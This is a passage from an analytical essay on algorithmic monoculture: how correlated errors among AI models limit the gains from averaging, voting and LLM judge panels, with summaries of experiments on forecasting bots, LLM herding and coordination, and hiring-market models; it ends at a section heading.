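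Even strong convergence wouldn't by itself explain shared errors. Models that converged on an accurate picture of the world would agree because they were right. They would share errors only where the common picture was wrong or too coarse, for example if it barely distinguished two diseases that need different treatments.

A simpler explanation is that accurate models make few ordinary mistakes, so the questions they still get wrong are mostly hard or mislabelled. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. Suppose also that the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. The table shows the expected results for two pairs of models.

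| | Less accurate pair | More accurate pair |
|---|---|---|
| Real error rate of each model | 30% | 3% |
| Questions on which both are marked wrong | 104.4 | 20.5 |
| Same answer on those questions | 39.6 | 19.1 |
| Agreement when both are marked wrong | 38% | 93% |

The more accurate pair looks far more alike, but nearly all of its "shared errors" are correct answers that the answer key marks wrong. Hard questions with a tempting wrong option can have a similar effect, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are close to the right one. Jo and colleagues' adjustment for difficulty doesn't establish how much of the link between accuracy and shared errors comes from hard questions.

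In the table, the number of matching answers marked wrong falls by half while the agreement rate more than doubles. A firm deciding whether to trust a panel should go by the number. When the firm checks its answer key, it should start with the questions on which its best models agree with one another but disagree with the key.

That check won't catch models that have learned mistakes in the answer key, because scoring against the key counts those mistakes as correct. About 3 percent of the words in the VoxPopuli transcripts appear to be wrong. Lebryk and colleagues point out that any model with an error rate below 3 percent on that benchmark must be reproducing some of the transcribers' mistakes.

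## Comparing one shared model with a varied group

A firm that has measured the correlation between its models' errors, ρ, can work out whether to rely on one good model or combine several different ones. The choice also depends on how much accuracy the firm would lose by using the different models. The calculation is exact when the models' answers are numbers that can be averaged, but less reliable when the models vote.

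### The error that averaging leaves behind

Take n models that each have an error variance of σ², with the same correlation ρ between every pair and no overall tendency to guess high or low. The variance of their summed errors has n terms of σ², one for each model, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n², which gives

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

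The second term in the brackets shrinks as n grows. The first doesn't depend on n, so adding models doesn't remove it. When ρ is 0.2, for example, averaging ten models cuts the error variance to 28 percent of a single model's, and averaging a million would only cut it to 20 percent. If the models tend to guess high by the same amount, averaging doesn't remove that bias either, and it adds to the total error.

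### Ten weaker models against one better one

Suppose the shared model has an error variance of 1, and the alternative is the average of ten weaker models with a variance of 2 each. If the correlation ρ between the weaker models' errors is 0.2, their average has a variance of 2 × (0.2 + 0.08), or 0.56, and is much more accurate than the shared model. If ρ is 0.6, the average has a variance of 2 × (0.6 + 0.04), or 1.28, and the shared model is more accurate. The two options are equally accurate when ρ is about 0.44.

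More generally, if each weaker model has R times the error variance of the shared one, the break-even correlation is (n/R − 1)/(n − 1). As n grows, this approaches 1/R.

| Error variance of each weaker model | Break-even ρ with ten models | Break-even ρ with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The columns are close together, so if a group of ten does worse than the single model, adding more models of the same kind will rarely change the result. At a correlation of 0.65, about the level in the résumé ratings, even an unlimited group would beat a single better model only if each member's error variance was less than about 1.5 times that model's. If mistakes in the human ratings inflated the measured correlation, the group could win with members above that limit.

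The firm can also combine the better model with the ten weaker ones. Suppose ρ is 0.6 for every pair, including pairs with the better model. The best weighted average puts about three quarters of the weight on the better model and has an error variance of 0.96, slightly below the better model's own variance of 1. But a simple average of all eleven has a variance of 1.21. The weaker models add a little useful information, but weighting all the models equally adds more error than that information removes. Once ρ exceeds 0.71, any positive weight on the weaker models makes the result worse.

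### When the models vote

Many AI systems choose a category, such as "approve" or "reject", and a group of them usually decides by majority vote. The classic argument for such groups is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when voters answer a yes-or-no question and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. As the group grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right. If each voter is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time in a group of three, 90 percent in a group of nine, and 98 percent in a group of 25.

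The theorem fails when some questions mislead most of the voters. On those questions each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The table compares three groups whose members are each right 70 percent of the time overall. Within each type of question, the voters' errors are independent.

| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of nine | Majority of a very large group |
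|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | 90% | 100% |
| 80% on four fifths of questions, 30% on the rest | 80% | 80% |
| 87% on three fifths of questions, 45% on the rest | 75% | 60% |

In the last two groups, the correlation between two voters' right-or-wrong marks is about the same (0.19 and 0.20), yet a very large panel is clearly better than one voter in the second group and clearly worse in the third. An analyst can calculate a group's accuracy from ρ and the error variance if the group averages its answers, but if it votes, the analyst also has to know how often most members are wrong together.

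### The effective number of votes

The variance formula also gives the effective number of votes. The average of m independent models has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance of n correlated models and solving for m gives

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Statisticians use the same formula, named after Leslie Kish, to work out how much precision a survey loses when its respondents resemble one another. The effective number of votes can never exceed 1/ρ. The ten weaker models are worth 3.6 votes when ρ is 0.2 and 1.6 when it is 0.6. Because each has twice the shared model's error variance, the group beats the shared model whenever it is worth more than two votes. If each has R times the shared model's error variance, the group wins when it is worth more than R votes.

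### Nine judges worth about two

Some developers grade AI models' work with a panel of other models, in the hope that the graders' mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Apple researcher Guneet Kohli measured how much such a panel helps. The panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

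With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if the same models had made independent errors. The table gives the results for the main test (MNLI) and three others.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model | Panel with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
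| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's lead on the main test is within the margin of error, and the best model beat the panel on the other three tasks. But Kohli identified the best model using the correct answers, which a firm may not have. The nine models averaged about 67.5 percent on the main test, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked model would on average. A panel is therefore still useful to someone who can't tell which model is best.

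Enlarging the panel added little. Groups of five models were worth 1.96 votes on average, and the last four models together added only 0.22. Removing a model improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. A panel with only the best model from each company was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent.

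Kohli then tried to improve the voting. One method estimated each model's typical mistakes from the votes alone. It closed 10.5 percent of the gap between the real panel and the independent one on AlphaNLI, but made the panel less accurate on the main test. Another gave more weight to models with better records, and closed less than 1 percent of the gap on the main test. A third gave less weight to models whose errors coincided. It closed 20.6 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI. Kohli judged this third method unstable, and the study's headline result, that better weighting closes at most 11 percent of the gap, excludes it.

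Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can recover information the panel doesn't have may go too far. At least one of the nine models was right on 949 of the 1,000 main items, although some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since each item had only three options. The methods in the study gave a model the same weight on items with similar votes, whatever the sentences were about. A method that weighted the models according to the content of each question might do better.

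### How much of the shortfall comes from the questions

The main test was unusual because people often disagreed about the answers. At least 80 percent of the labellers agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. If 45 people choose "implies" and 40 choose "neither", several models that choose "neither" will count as making the same error, though their reading is reasonable. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 clearer items the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench, where the correct answers don't depend on a vote, it was worth 1.99. The RewardBench figure is weaker evidence because the models were so accurate there that mistakes in the answer key could account for many of their shared errors.

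Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty by sorting the items into three groups according to how much people disagreed about them. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap on the main test, or 13.5 percent with ten groups. Jo and colleagues found a much larger effect, which is compatible with this result because they estimated difficulty from the models' mistakes rather than from people's disagreements. When people find a question easy but every model gets it wrong, Jo and colleagues count it as hard, while Kohli counts it as easy and treats the shared failure as correlation.

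A further calculation in the study gives a fairer standard than nine full votes. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item. The labels had only the item in common, but on the main test they were worth 5.8 votes, because people mislabel some items more often than others. By the same formula, nine such labels would be worth about 5.5 votes. So any panel of nine would probably have lost several votes because of the items alone, and the models lost about three more.

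The 94 percent is therefore best read as a measure of how much accuracy is lost to correlation in principle. It describes nine models that are each wrong about a third of the time but almost never for the same reason, and nobody has built such a panel for ambiguous sentences. Kohli suggests that halving the average correlation to 0.20 would raise the panel to 3.5 votes and close about half the gap. The 3.5 votes follow from the formula, but the effect on the gap is uncertain, since groups with the same correlation can differ widely in how accurate their majorities are.

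Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. In Chen's test of 67 models, the average correlation was 0.53, which implies that the 67 together were worth 1.9 independent votes.

### Pooling the varied models into one

The comparison so far has been between one model and a group whose answers somebody combines. But firms often act separately, each on its own model's answer, and the benefits of variety appear only in the overall result. Hedden and Raghavan compare this arrangement with one in which every firm uses the same algorithm. They agree that variety has the advantage on information if the shared algorithm is only about as good as each of the varied ones.

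But they point out that a developer could combine the varied algorithms into a single "ensemble" for everyone to use. This ensemble would do at least as well as the varied group, since it could run every member and copy the group's decisions. It can usually do better, because it can use all the estimates for every decision, while each decision in a varied group uses only one algorithm's estimate.

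In the earlier example, ten firms either share the better model, use one weaker model each, or all use the average of the ten weaker models. The correlation between the weaker models is 0.2.

| What the ten firms use | Individual error | Group error |
|---|---|---|
| The same better model | 1 | 1 |
| A different weaker model each | 2 | 0.56 |
| The average of the ten weaker models | 0.56 | 0.56 |

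As in the house-price case, variety without pooling helps only those who rely on the group's average. With pooling, everyone gains.

Hedden and Raghavan tested the idea in simulated hiring markets with 1,000 candidates. Candidates' true quality had a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The firms used one shared estimate, an independent estimate each, or the average of all the independent estimates. Firms using the average hired the best candidates, whether they hired in turn or simultaneously. Firms with separate estimates came a close second, and those with one shared estimate were further behind.

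The simulation used independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves consider implausible for both algorithms and people. Correlated errors would shrink the advantage. Pooling ten estimates reduces the error variance from 0.25 to 0.025 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.16 if the correlation ρ between them is 0.6.

They also doubt that pooling is practical. One hiring algorithm might use a personality test and another a candidate's social media posts. Each source adds only a little once the other is available, and collecting data, cleaning it and building models is expensive, so the developer of a central algorithm may not use both. They expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm that finds good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks has an advantage over its rivals.

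Part of this obstacle is small for AI products, because a firm can rent access to ten models and average their answers with a short program. Pooling information that only one firm has is harder. The heat-pump firms would have to share their order records, and the pooled forecast could then lead them to spend less on collecting new records, as in Ui's model, which would reduce the variety the pool depends on.

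Pooling can also stop a group from learning. In another simulation by Hedden and Raghavan, 1,000 people chose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, each picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone saw all earlier results, an unlucky start could lead them to abandon the better option for good. When the people were split into groups that couldn't see one another's results, it was more likely that at least one group would keep trying the better option, and the combined record identified it more often. Hedden and Raghavan regard this as perhaps the most compelling objection to a single shared algorithm. A pooled algorithm could avoid the problem by deliberately testing uncertain options, but its users may not want to accept the worse results that testing can bring.

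### A team of forecasting bots

Forecasting tournaments test pooling on questions whose answers no model could have seen in training, because the events haven't happened yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a Metaculus contest between a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. The bots finished 0.26 points per question behind, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened, so this gap means that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 0.3 percent lower than the professionals did.

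A team of bots could tie with professionals even if pooling didn't help, because the best bot might have done as well alone. Metaculus checked this for its spring 2026 tournament, where the ten-bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals. The top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Pooling beat the best single bot, but on only 99 questions, and Metaculus warns that the differences among the smaller team sizes, including a team of one, are within the noise. The comparison was at least fair, because Metaculus chose the team members by their scores on questions that the professionals didn't answer.

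The summer results are indirect evidence that the bots gained something from pooling. Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, yet the bots' team matched the professionals' team.

The comparison probably understates the benefits of pooling, because many of the single bots already combined several forecasts. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several research processes side by side and combined the forecasts from repeated runs. The best open-source bot took the median of forecasts from several companies' models, and its developer included Grok because its errors were only weakly correlated with the others'. Metaculus also found that, among the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey, nine used GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. Ten bots that rely partly on the same model are likely to provide much less information than ten independent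 forecasts.

Large teams did badly. In the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and in the spring performance started to decline beyond about ten members. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which giving weaker models equal weight can add more error than their information removes. Metaculus pooled yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which doesn't weight bots by their record. Metaculus suggests that future teams should combine strong bots with complementary skills instead of adding the next bot on the leaderboard.

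The forecasting bots seem to have gained more from pooling than Kohli's judges did, and several differences could explain this. Forecasts are probabilities, so pooling them can reflect each bot's uncertainty, whereas a majority vote ignores how confident each judge is. Metaculus also selected its team for skill. The bots searched for their own evidence, so each could find something the others had missed. Kohli's judges all read the same two sentences and had no private signal, so the panel could benefit only from differences between the models.

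## Testing how AI agents weigh shared information and their own

In Morris and Shin's model, agents give a shared forecast more weight than its accuracy justifies only if they gain by matching one another. Only experiments can show whether AI agents behave this way. A language model might ignore a reward described in its instructions, or match other agents even when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

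### What a direct test would measure

The best template is the experiment that Cornand and Heinemann ran with pairs of people. To repeat it with language models, a researcher would give each agent a forecast that all the agents receive and an estimate that no other agent has, and say how accurate each one is. The researcher would then ask for an answer under different rewards. If an agent moves a fraction w of the way from its own estimate to the forecast, w is its weight on the public signal. Rearranging the earlier formula for the weight gives the coordination motive that the answer implies:

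r = 1 − α(1 − w)/(βw)

With equally precise signals, an agent that moves 60 percent of the way to the forecast behaves as if r were one third.

The test would need a condition that rewards only accuracy. Baeriswyl and Cornand's participants gave a poor public signal far too much weight even when they were only estimating a number, and a researcher relying on the formula alone would mistake that error for a wish to match. In another condition, the researcher should not tell the agents that the others also have the forecast, because the extra weight should then disappear. The signals' relative precision should also vary. In *Public information and the concern for coordination*, Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2020) found that people mostly acted as theory predicts in an extended version of the game, except when private information was very precise compared with public information,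 which is also when Morris and Shin's public signal does harm.

No published experiment appears to have given language models both the public and the private signal at once in this game, so nobody has directly measured the weight they put on the public signal or the r that their behaviour implies.

*Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) came closest. In its experiments, language models played investors deciding whether to withdraw from a fund early. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which falls on the investors who stay. If the fund must sell $1.20 of assets for every dollar it pays out, and half the investors leave, the rest receive 80 percent of what they would have if everyone had stayed. Each investor therefore has a reason to do what the others do.

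In one version of the experiment, all the investors knew how strong the fund's investments were, and in another each had only a private estimate. When the investments were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, the investors with common knowledge formed different beliefs about what the others would do, despite having identical instructions, and only some withdrew. Those with private estimates coordinated much more closely and withdrew when the investments' strength fell below roughly the cut-off that theory predicts. This doesn't refute Morris and Shin, because common knowledge in this game allows two stable outcomes, a full run or none, and gives investors no way to choose between them. No investor had both kinds of information, so the experiment can't show how the models would weigh one against the other.

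### Rewards for matching and for differing

The naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues tested the simpler question of whether models give more similar answers when there is a reward for matching. It covered 16 language models, 301 people and 12 categories, such as cities, colours and months. Each person took part in only one of three conditions: a free choice, a reward for matching or a reward for differing. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told about a reward. Every model answered every question 50 times in each condition, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

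| Who answered | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Models paired with other models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column measures primary monoculture, and the changes from it to the other two columns measure strategic monoculture. With no reason to match, copies of a model agree about four times as often as people do.

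Agents can respond to a reward for matching in two ways. They can choose the answer they think their partner would have given without the reward, or they can look for an answer that stands out as a meeting point, even if few would otherwise choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the second idea famous. When models could name any positive number, 5.8 percent of answers were 1 without a reward for matching, and 78.8 percent were 1 with it. Both strategies appeared in the models' written reasoning.

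The averages hide large differences between models. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92 or 93 percent of the time in every condition, so incentives hardly affected them. Copies of three of the 16 models agreed slightly less often with a reward for matching than without one. One reason may be that the instructions told models to "think thoroughly" only when there was a reward. When the researchers added that phrase to the condition without a reward, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 percent among the 14 models still available. From this lower baseline, the reward for matching adds about 28 percentage points instead of 16, and the reward for differing removes about 19 instead of 31. The split between the two kinds of monoculture therefore depends heavily on the baseline, although both rewards still change agreement in the expected direction.

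It is hard for copies of a model to give different answers because they can't communicate to agree on who will choose what. Their answers can differ only if the copies themselves differ or choose at random. A model that always gives its most likely answer will match its copy every time, whereas two agents picking months at random would match only one time in 12. The models often reasoned that they needed an obscure answer, but two copies looking for an obscure city can easily pick the same one.

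The models were able to differ more often than they did by default. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed only 12 percent of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but it did so in every condition, so the models became better at differing and worse at matching. Even at the highest temperature, they were worse at differing than people. Pairing different models also reduced both unwanted agreement, from 27 to 8 percent, and successful matching, from 72 to 52 percent. Giving the models personas based on the human participants brought copies closer to human behaviour but didn't help different models differ from one another.

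Morris and Shin's theory depends on what agents know about one another, yet telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points. This information changed the model's written reasoning much more, so what a model writes about its partner is a poor guide to how much it will adjust its answer.

These results show that most models respond to a coordination motive, but they don't show how much accuracy a model would give up to match, or why matching fails. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain the failures by borrowing a further condition from human experiments, in which models simply guess what another player would choose. This can separate a model that can't predict its partner from one that can but doesn't use the prediction.

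### Following others without a reward for matching

A trader who cares only about profit has no reason to match other traders, but can still learn from their trades. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) tested whether language models do this by repeating an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one at a time, each with a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time, and they can see the earlier trades and the current price. Before each trade, they state what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. A trader who would buy in both cases, or sell in both, is ignoring the signal. If that choice also follows the majority of earlier trades, it counts as herding.

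In the first version of the experiment, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so the best policy is to follow the private signal. The AI agents did so in 61 percent of decisions and people in 46 percent, and the agents never herded. In the second version, the price moves too slowly because the dealer who sets it doubts that there is any news about the asset. Earlier trades contain information that the price doesn't reflect, so herding can be profitable.

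| Decisions in the second version | People | AI agents | AI agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Herded when it was profitable (part of the row above) | 4% | 0% | 47% |

Hansen and Lee call following the private signal "rational" and suggest that AI traders could reduce the number of price bubbles. But in the second version, the agents often ignored useful evidence. In one round, four purchases and one sale had moved the price to 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, which would be correct only for someone who hadn't seen the trades. Given the trades, the values were 96 and 83, so the agent should have bought with either signal. Across the four models, only about 10 percent of the written explanations considered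 market trends.

Guidance changed this behavior and raised the agents' average expected profit from 3.8 to 15.0 in the experiment's currency. In the latest figures, guided agents herded in nearly half of all decisions, although an earlier draft, Hansen and Lee (2025), described them as reluctant to herd. The guidance told the models when the theory recommends herding, as well as asking them to maximize profit. Higher stakes alone had little effect. The agents followed their private signals 97 percent of the time when the currency was worthless and 95 percent when each unit was worth £1 million. A bank that tuned its trading agents for profit might therefore produce herding that tests of the untuned model would miss.

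Another variation shows how agents with private signals could make the same error. The agents followed their signals 99 percent of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but 51 percent of the time when Hansen and Lee swapped the colours. With the colours swapped, the agents planned to buy on bad news and sell on good news in 25 percent of decisions. If most traders had good news and their models all misread it this way, many would sell at the same time without having copied anyone.

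*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which AI agents herded more than people. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers compared agents that saw only the titles with separate groups of 720 agents that also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Seeing the counts changed which songs the agents recommended. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, this shift was on average about nine times as large as in the human experiment that the study was based on. When the software also ranked the songs by popularity, the shift was about four times as large.

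Early choices had lasting effects. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations in the ranked groups predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal in the independent population did. Models designed to reason before answering herded less, and in the ranked groups GPT-5's herding was close to the human level. The comparison with people is loose because the human participants listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the agents recommended lyrics.

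The two experiments probably produced different results because they gave agents different private evidence. Hansen and Lee's traders had a signal of known accuracy and a price to compare it with, which encourages a short calculation that leaves out the earlier trades. An agent can learn very little about a song from its title, so the counts may have been the best evidence it had when choosing what to read. Relying on the counts is sensible for one agent, but they become less informative as more agents do so. Hansen and Lee's four models are also several generations old, but age alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because newer and more capable models tended to herd less in the song experiment.

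How agents learn about one another may also matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines an experiment in which a model read a summary of how many others had chosen each answer and then tended to follow the majority. When agents instead had to work out one another's opinions from a discussion, the herding shrank, and in some set-ups it vanished. This criticism applies only partly to Hashemi and colleagues' experiment, because its counts came from choices that earlier agents had really made. Their agents also read a tally, but so would an agent choosing software by download count.

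### Reading other traders' information from prices

If agents can't work out what others know, private information may never reach the group. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tests this with small prediction markets. Three AI traders each receive part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, and trade a contract that pays 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if no. A trader who sees the price rise can infer that someone has evidence for yes, combine that with their own, and trade again. In theory, fully rational traders would always end up at the correct price.

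The experiment had four levels of difficulty. The easiest required a trader to infer only one other trader's signal. The hardest was based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people can see whether others' faces are dirty but not their own, and must work out whether their own is dirty from how the others act. Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models. In the median market, the price implied a probability of almost 1 for the correct answer at the two easier levels, 0.73 at the third and 0.5 at the hardest, no better than chance. The average result was much worse than the median, mainly because prices in the worst fifth of markets were far off.

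Letting the traders post comments made no significant difference. In 99 percent of markets, their public comments left out much of what they wrote in their private notes. Running the market for longer also made no significant difference, and telling new traders what had worked in earlier markets didn't help. But markets with more capable models settled confidently on the wrong answer less often.

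In April 2026 Galanis added GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models pooled their information more often at the three easier levels but not at the hardest, where prices tended to stay near 0.5 instead of moving to the wrong answer. That is still an improvement for anyone who relies on the price, because a price near 0.5 at least shows that the answer is uncertain.

Galanis concludes that AI agents, much like people, struggle when they need more than about two levels of reasoning about others. A guessing game inspired by Keynes's contest gives a slightly higher figure for AI models. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two thirds of the average. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33, a player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on towards zero. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural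 Games*, cites an experiment in which leading models guessed about 18 and people about 37, which corresponds to between two and three steps of reasoning for the models and about one for people.

The difference could matter because in Morris and Shin's game a more precise public signal can make agents less accurate only if some of them reason to level 3. Teo concludes from tests of Qwen models that how deeply a model reasons depends on its size, and that the models don't adjust this depth during a game. People in a group reason to different levels, whereas agents built on one model might all reach level 3. But a level in one game isn't equivalent to the same level in another, and the guessing game has no public or private signals.

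### When observers count one AI verdict many times

Even if every agent gives shared information the right weight, someone who sees only their answers can draw the wrong conclusion. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* calculates how large this mistake can be when many people see the same AI verdict on a news story before judging the story themselves.

Suppose an AI judges whether stories are true and is right 85 percent of the time, while each reader's own impression is right 70 percent of the time. The AI's verdict is the stronger evidence, so a sensible reader follows it even when their own impression disagrees. The AI calls a story true, and ten readers agree. An observer who knows the readers followed the AI has only the AI's verdict as evidence, which gives odds of 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1, that the story is true. An observer who thinks the readers judged independently multiplies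 odds of 70 to 30 ten times and gets about 4,800 to 1. An eleventh reader who agreed would more than double the second observer's odds without adding any evidence.

If the AI is less accurate than the readers, the first few readers follow their own impressions until enough of them agree to start a cascade. An informed observer can count the AI's verdict and those first few judgments as evidence, but not the later ones. The other observer still becomes more overconfident with every new reader.

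The early judgments can also correct the AI. When impressions are right 70 percent of the time and the AI is slightly less accurate, the readers overturn a wrong verdict about 62 percent of the time, but they also sometimes overturn a correct one.

The study compares this theory with an earlier experiment on people, which produced 480 sequences of 11 readers each. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, and the readers' own impressions were right about 51.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A perfectly rational reader would have given the AI's verdict about 18 times as much weight as their own impression. The average reader gave it about half as much. Even so, one AI verdict influenced readers about as much as the judgments of 3.5 earlier readers, or about six if they saw the verdict before forming an impression.

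When the AI was wrong, groups that saw its verdict were right well under half the time, compared with about 54 percent for groups without AI. Although the average reader gave the shared signal far too little weight, the signal's errors still spread through the group. AI agents that read one another's answers can also make the observer's mistake, especially if the answers aren't labeled with the base model that produced them.

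## Judging settings where the systems compete for the same things

Most of the agents discussed so far gained by matching one another or cared only about being right. But many AI systems will compete for things that only some of them can have, such as a good job applicant or an empty road. If the heat-pump firms use their forecasts to decide how many pumps to build, they compete in this way and have a negative coordination motive r.

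### Leaning away from the shared forecast

The formula for the weight on a public signal, α/(α + β(1 − r)), also works when r is negative. Suppose r is −1, and the forecast and each firm's records each have an error variance of 100 (in thousands of units, squared). A firm then gives the forecast a weight of 1/3, instead of the 1/2 that accuracy alone would justify. Angeletos and Pavan explain that the forecast is the better guide to what rivals will do, so a firm that wants to differ from them relies on it less. In a very large group, the lower weight reduces group error from 25 to about 11.

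But a firm can give a shared error less weight only if it can separate that error from the rest of its evidence. Suppose the base model also reads the records, and half of the records' error variance comes from misreadings that all the firms share. Then no choice of weights can bring group error below 33, and the average estimate is typically off by at least 5,800 units, compared with 3,300 when the firms' records have unrelated errors.

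Angeletos and Pavan prove a related result for groups whose members already weight their signals as is best for the group. If r is negative and accuracy stays the same, the members do worse as their errors become more correlated. A more accurate shared forecast still helps them, but when r is −1 and the two signals are equally precise, it helps only half as much as an equal improvement in their private records.

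### Two firms and one ranking

Employers face a similar problem when they want to hire the same people. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one candidate from the same pool and agree on what makes a candidate good. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm from an outside vendor. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

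Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two ordinary. Each firm's evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and third 20 percent. For the algorithm, the figures are 70, 15 and 15 percent. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
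| Its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| The shared algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Yet when both use it, each firm's chance is 42.5 percent, down from 44 percent when both used their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow everyone's journey.

Whichever firm hires last bears the loss. If its rival has missed the excellent candidate, the firm's own evaluator makes an independent judgment and finds her 70 percent of the time. A firm using the algorithm has to take the next name on the same list its rival used, and that is the excellent candidate only half the time.

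Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the paradox can occur whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better on average than the one below. A firm hiring last therefore does better with a new, independent ranking than with the next name on the list its rival used. Second, the firm hiring last does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

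The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own evaluator. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, adopting the algorithm is no better for the firm than using its own evaluator against a rival with the algorithm, which by the second condition is worse than if both firms used evaluators. If the algorithm is slightly better still, both firms adopt it but remain worse off than if both used evaluators.

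This happens only when the algorithm's advantage is small. In the example, an algorithm that ranked the excellent candidate first 80 percent of the time and second 10 percent of the time would raise each firm's chance to 45 percent, so sharing it would help both. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also small. In one case with three candidates, the firms lose about 4 percent of the value of their hires. In another with three firms, the average value is 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it.

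Under some assumptions about errors, the loss disappears. The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking by drawing candidates one at a time, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. In this model, the next candidate on a ranking that a rival has already picked from is exactly as good a choice as one from a new ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan even find a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. They recommend simulation to check which case applies.

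In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) calculate how bad outcomes can get with any number of firms and sources of advice. If every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, firms that each choose their best source get at least half the total value they could have had. The proof starts with the candidates the firms would hire under the best possible choice of sources. If other firms have already hired candidates worth at least half of that value, the firms together already have that half. Otherwise, candidates worth at least half of it are still available, and firms could get them by switching source. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

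The guarantee weakens if the sources are biased. If a source can be up to twice as likely to rank two candidates in the wrong order as in the right one, the guaranteed share falls from a half to a fifth. With no limit on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

### Reading the same source

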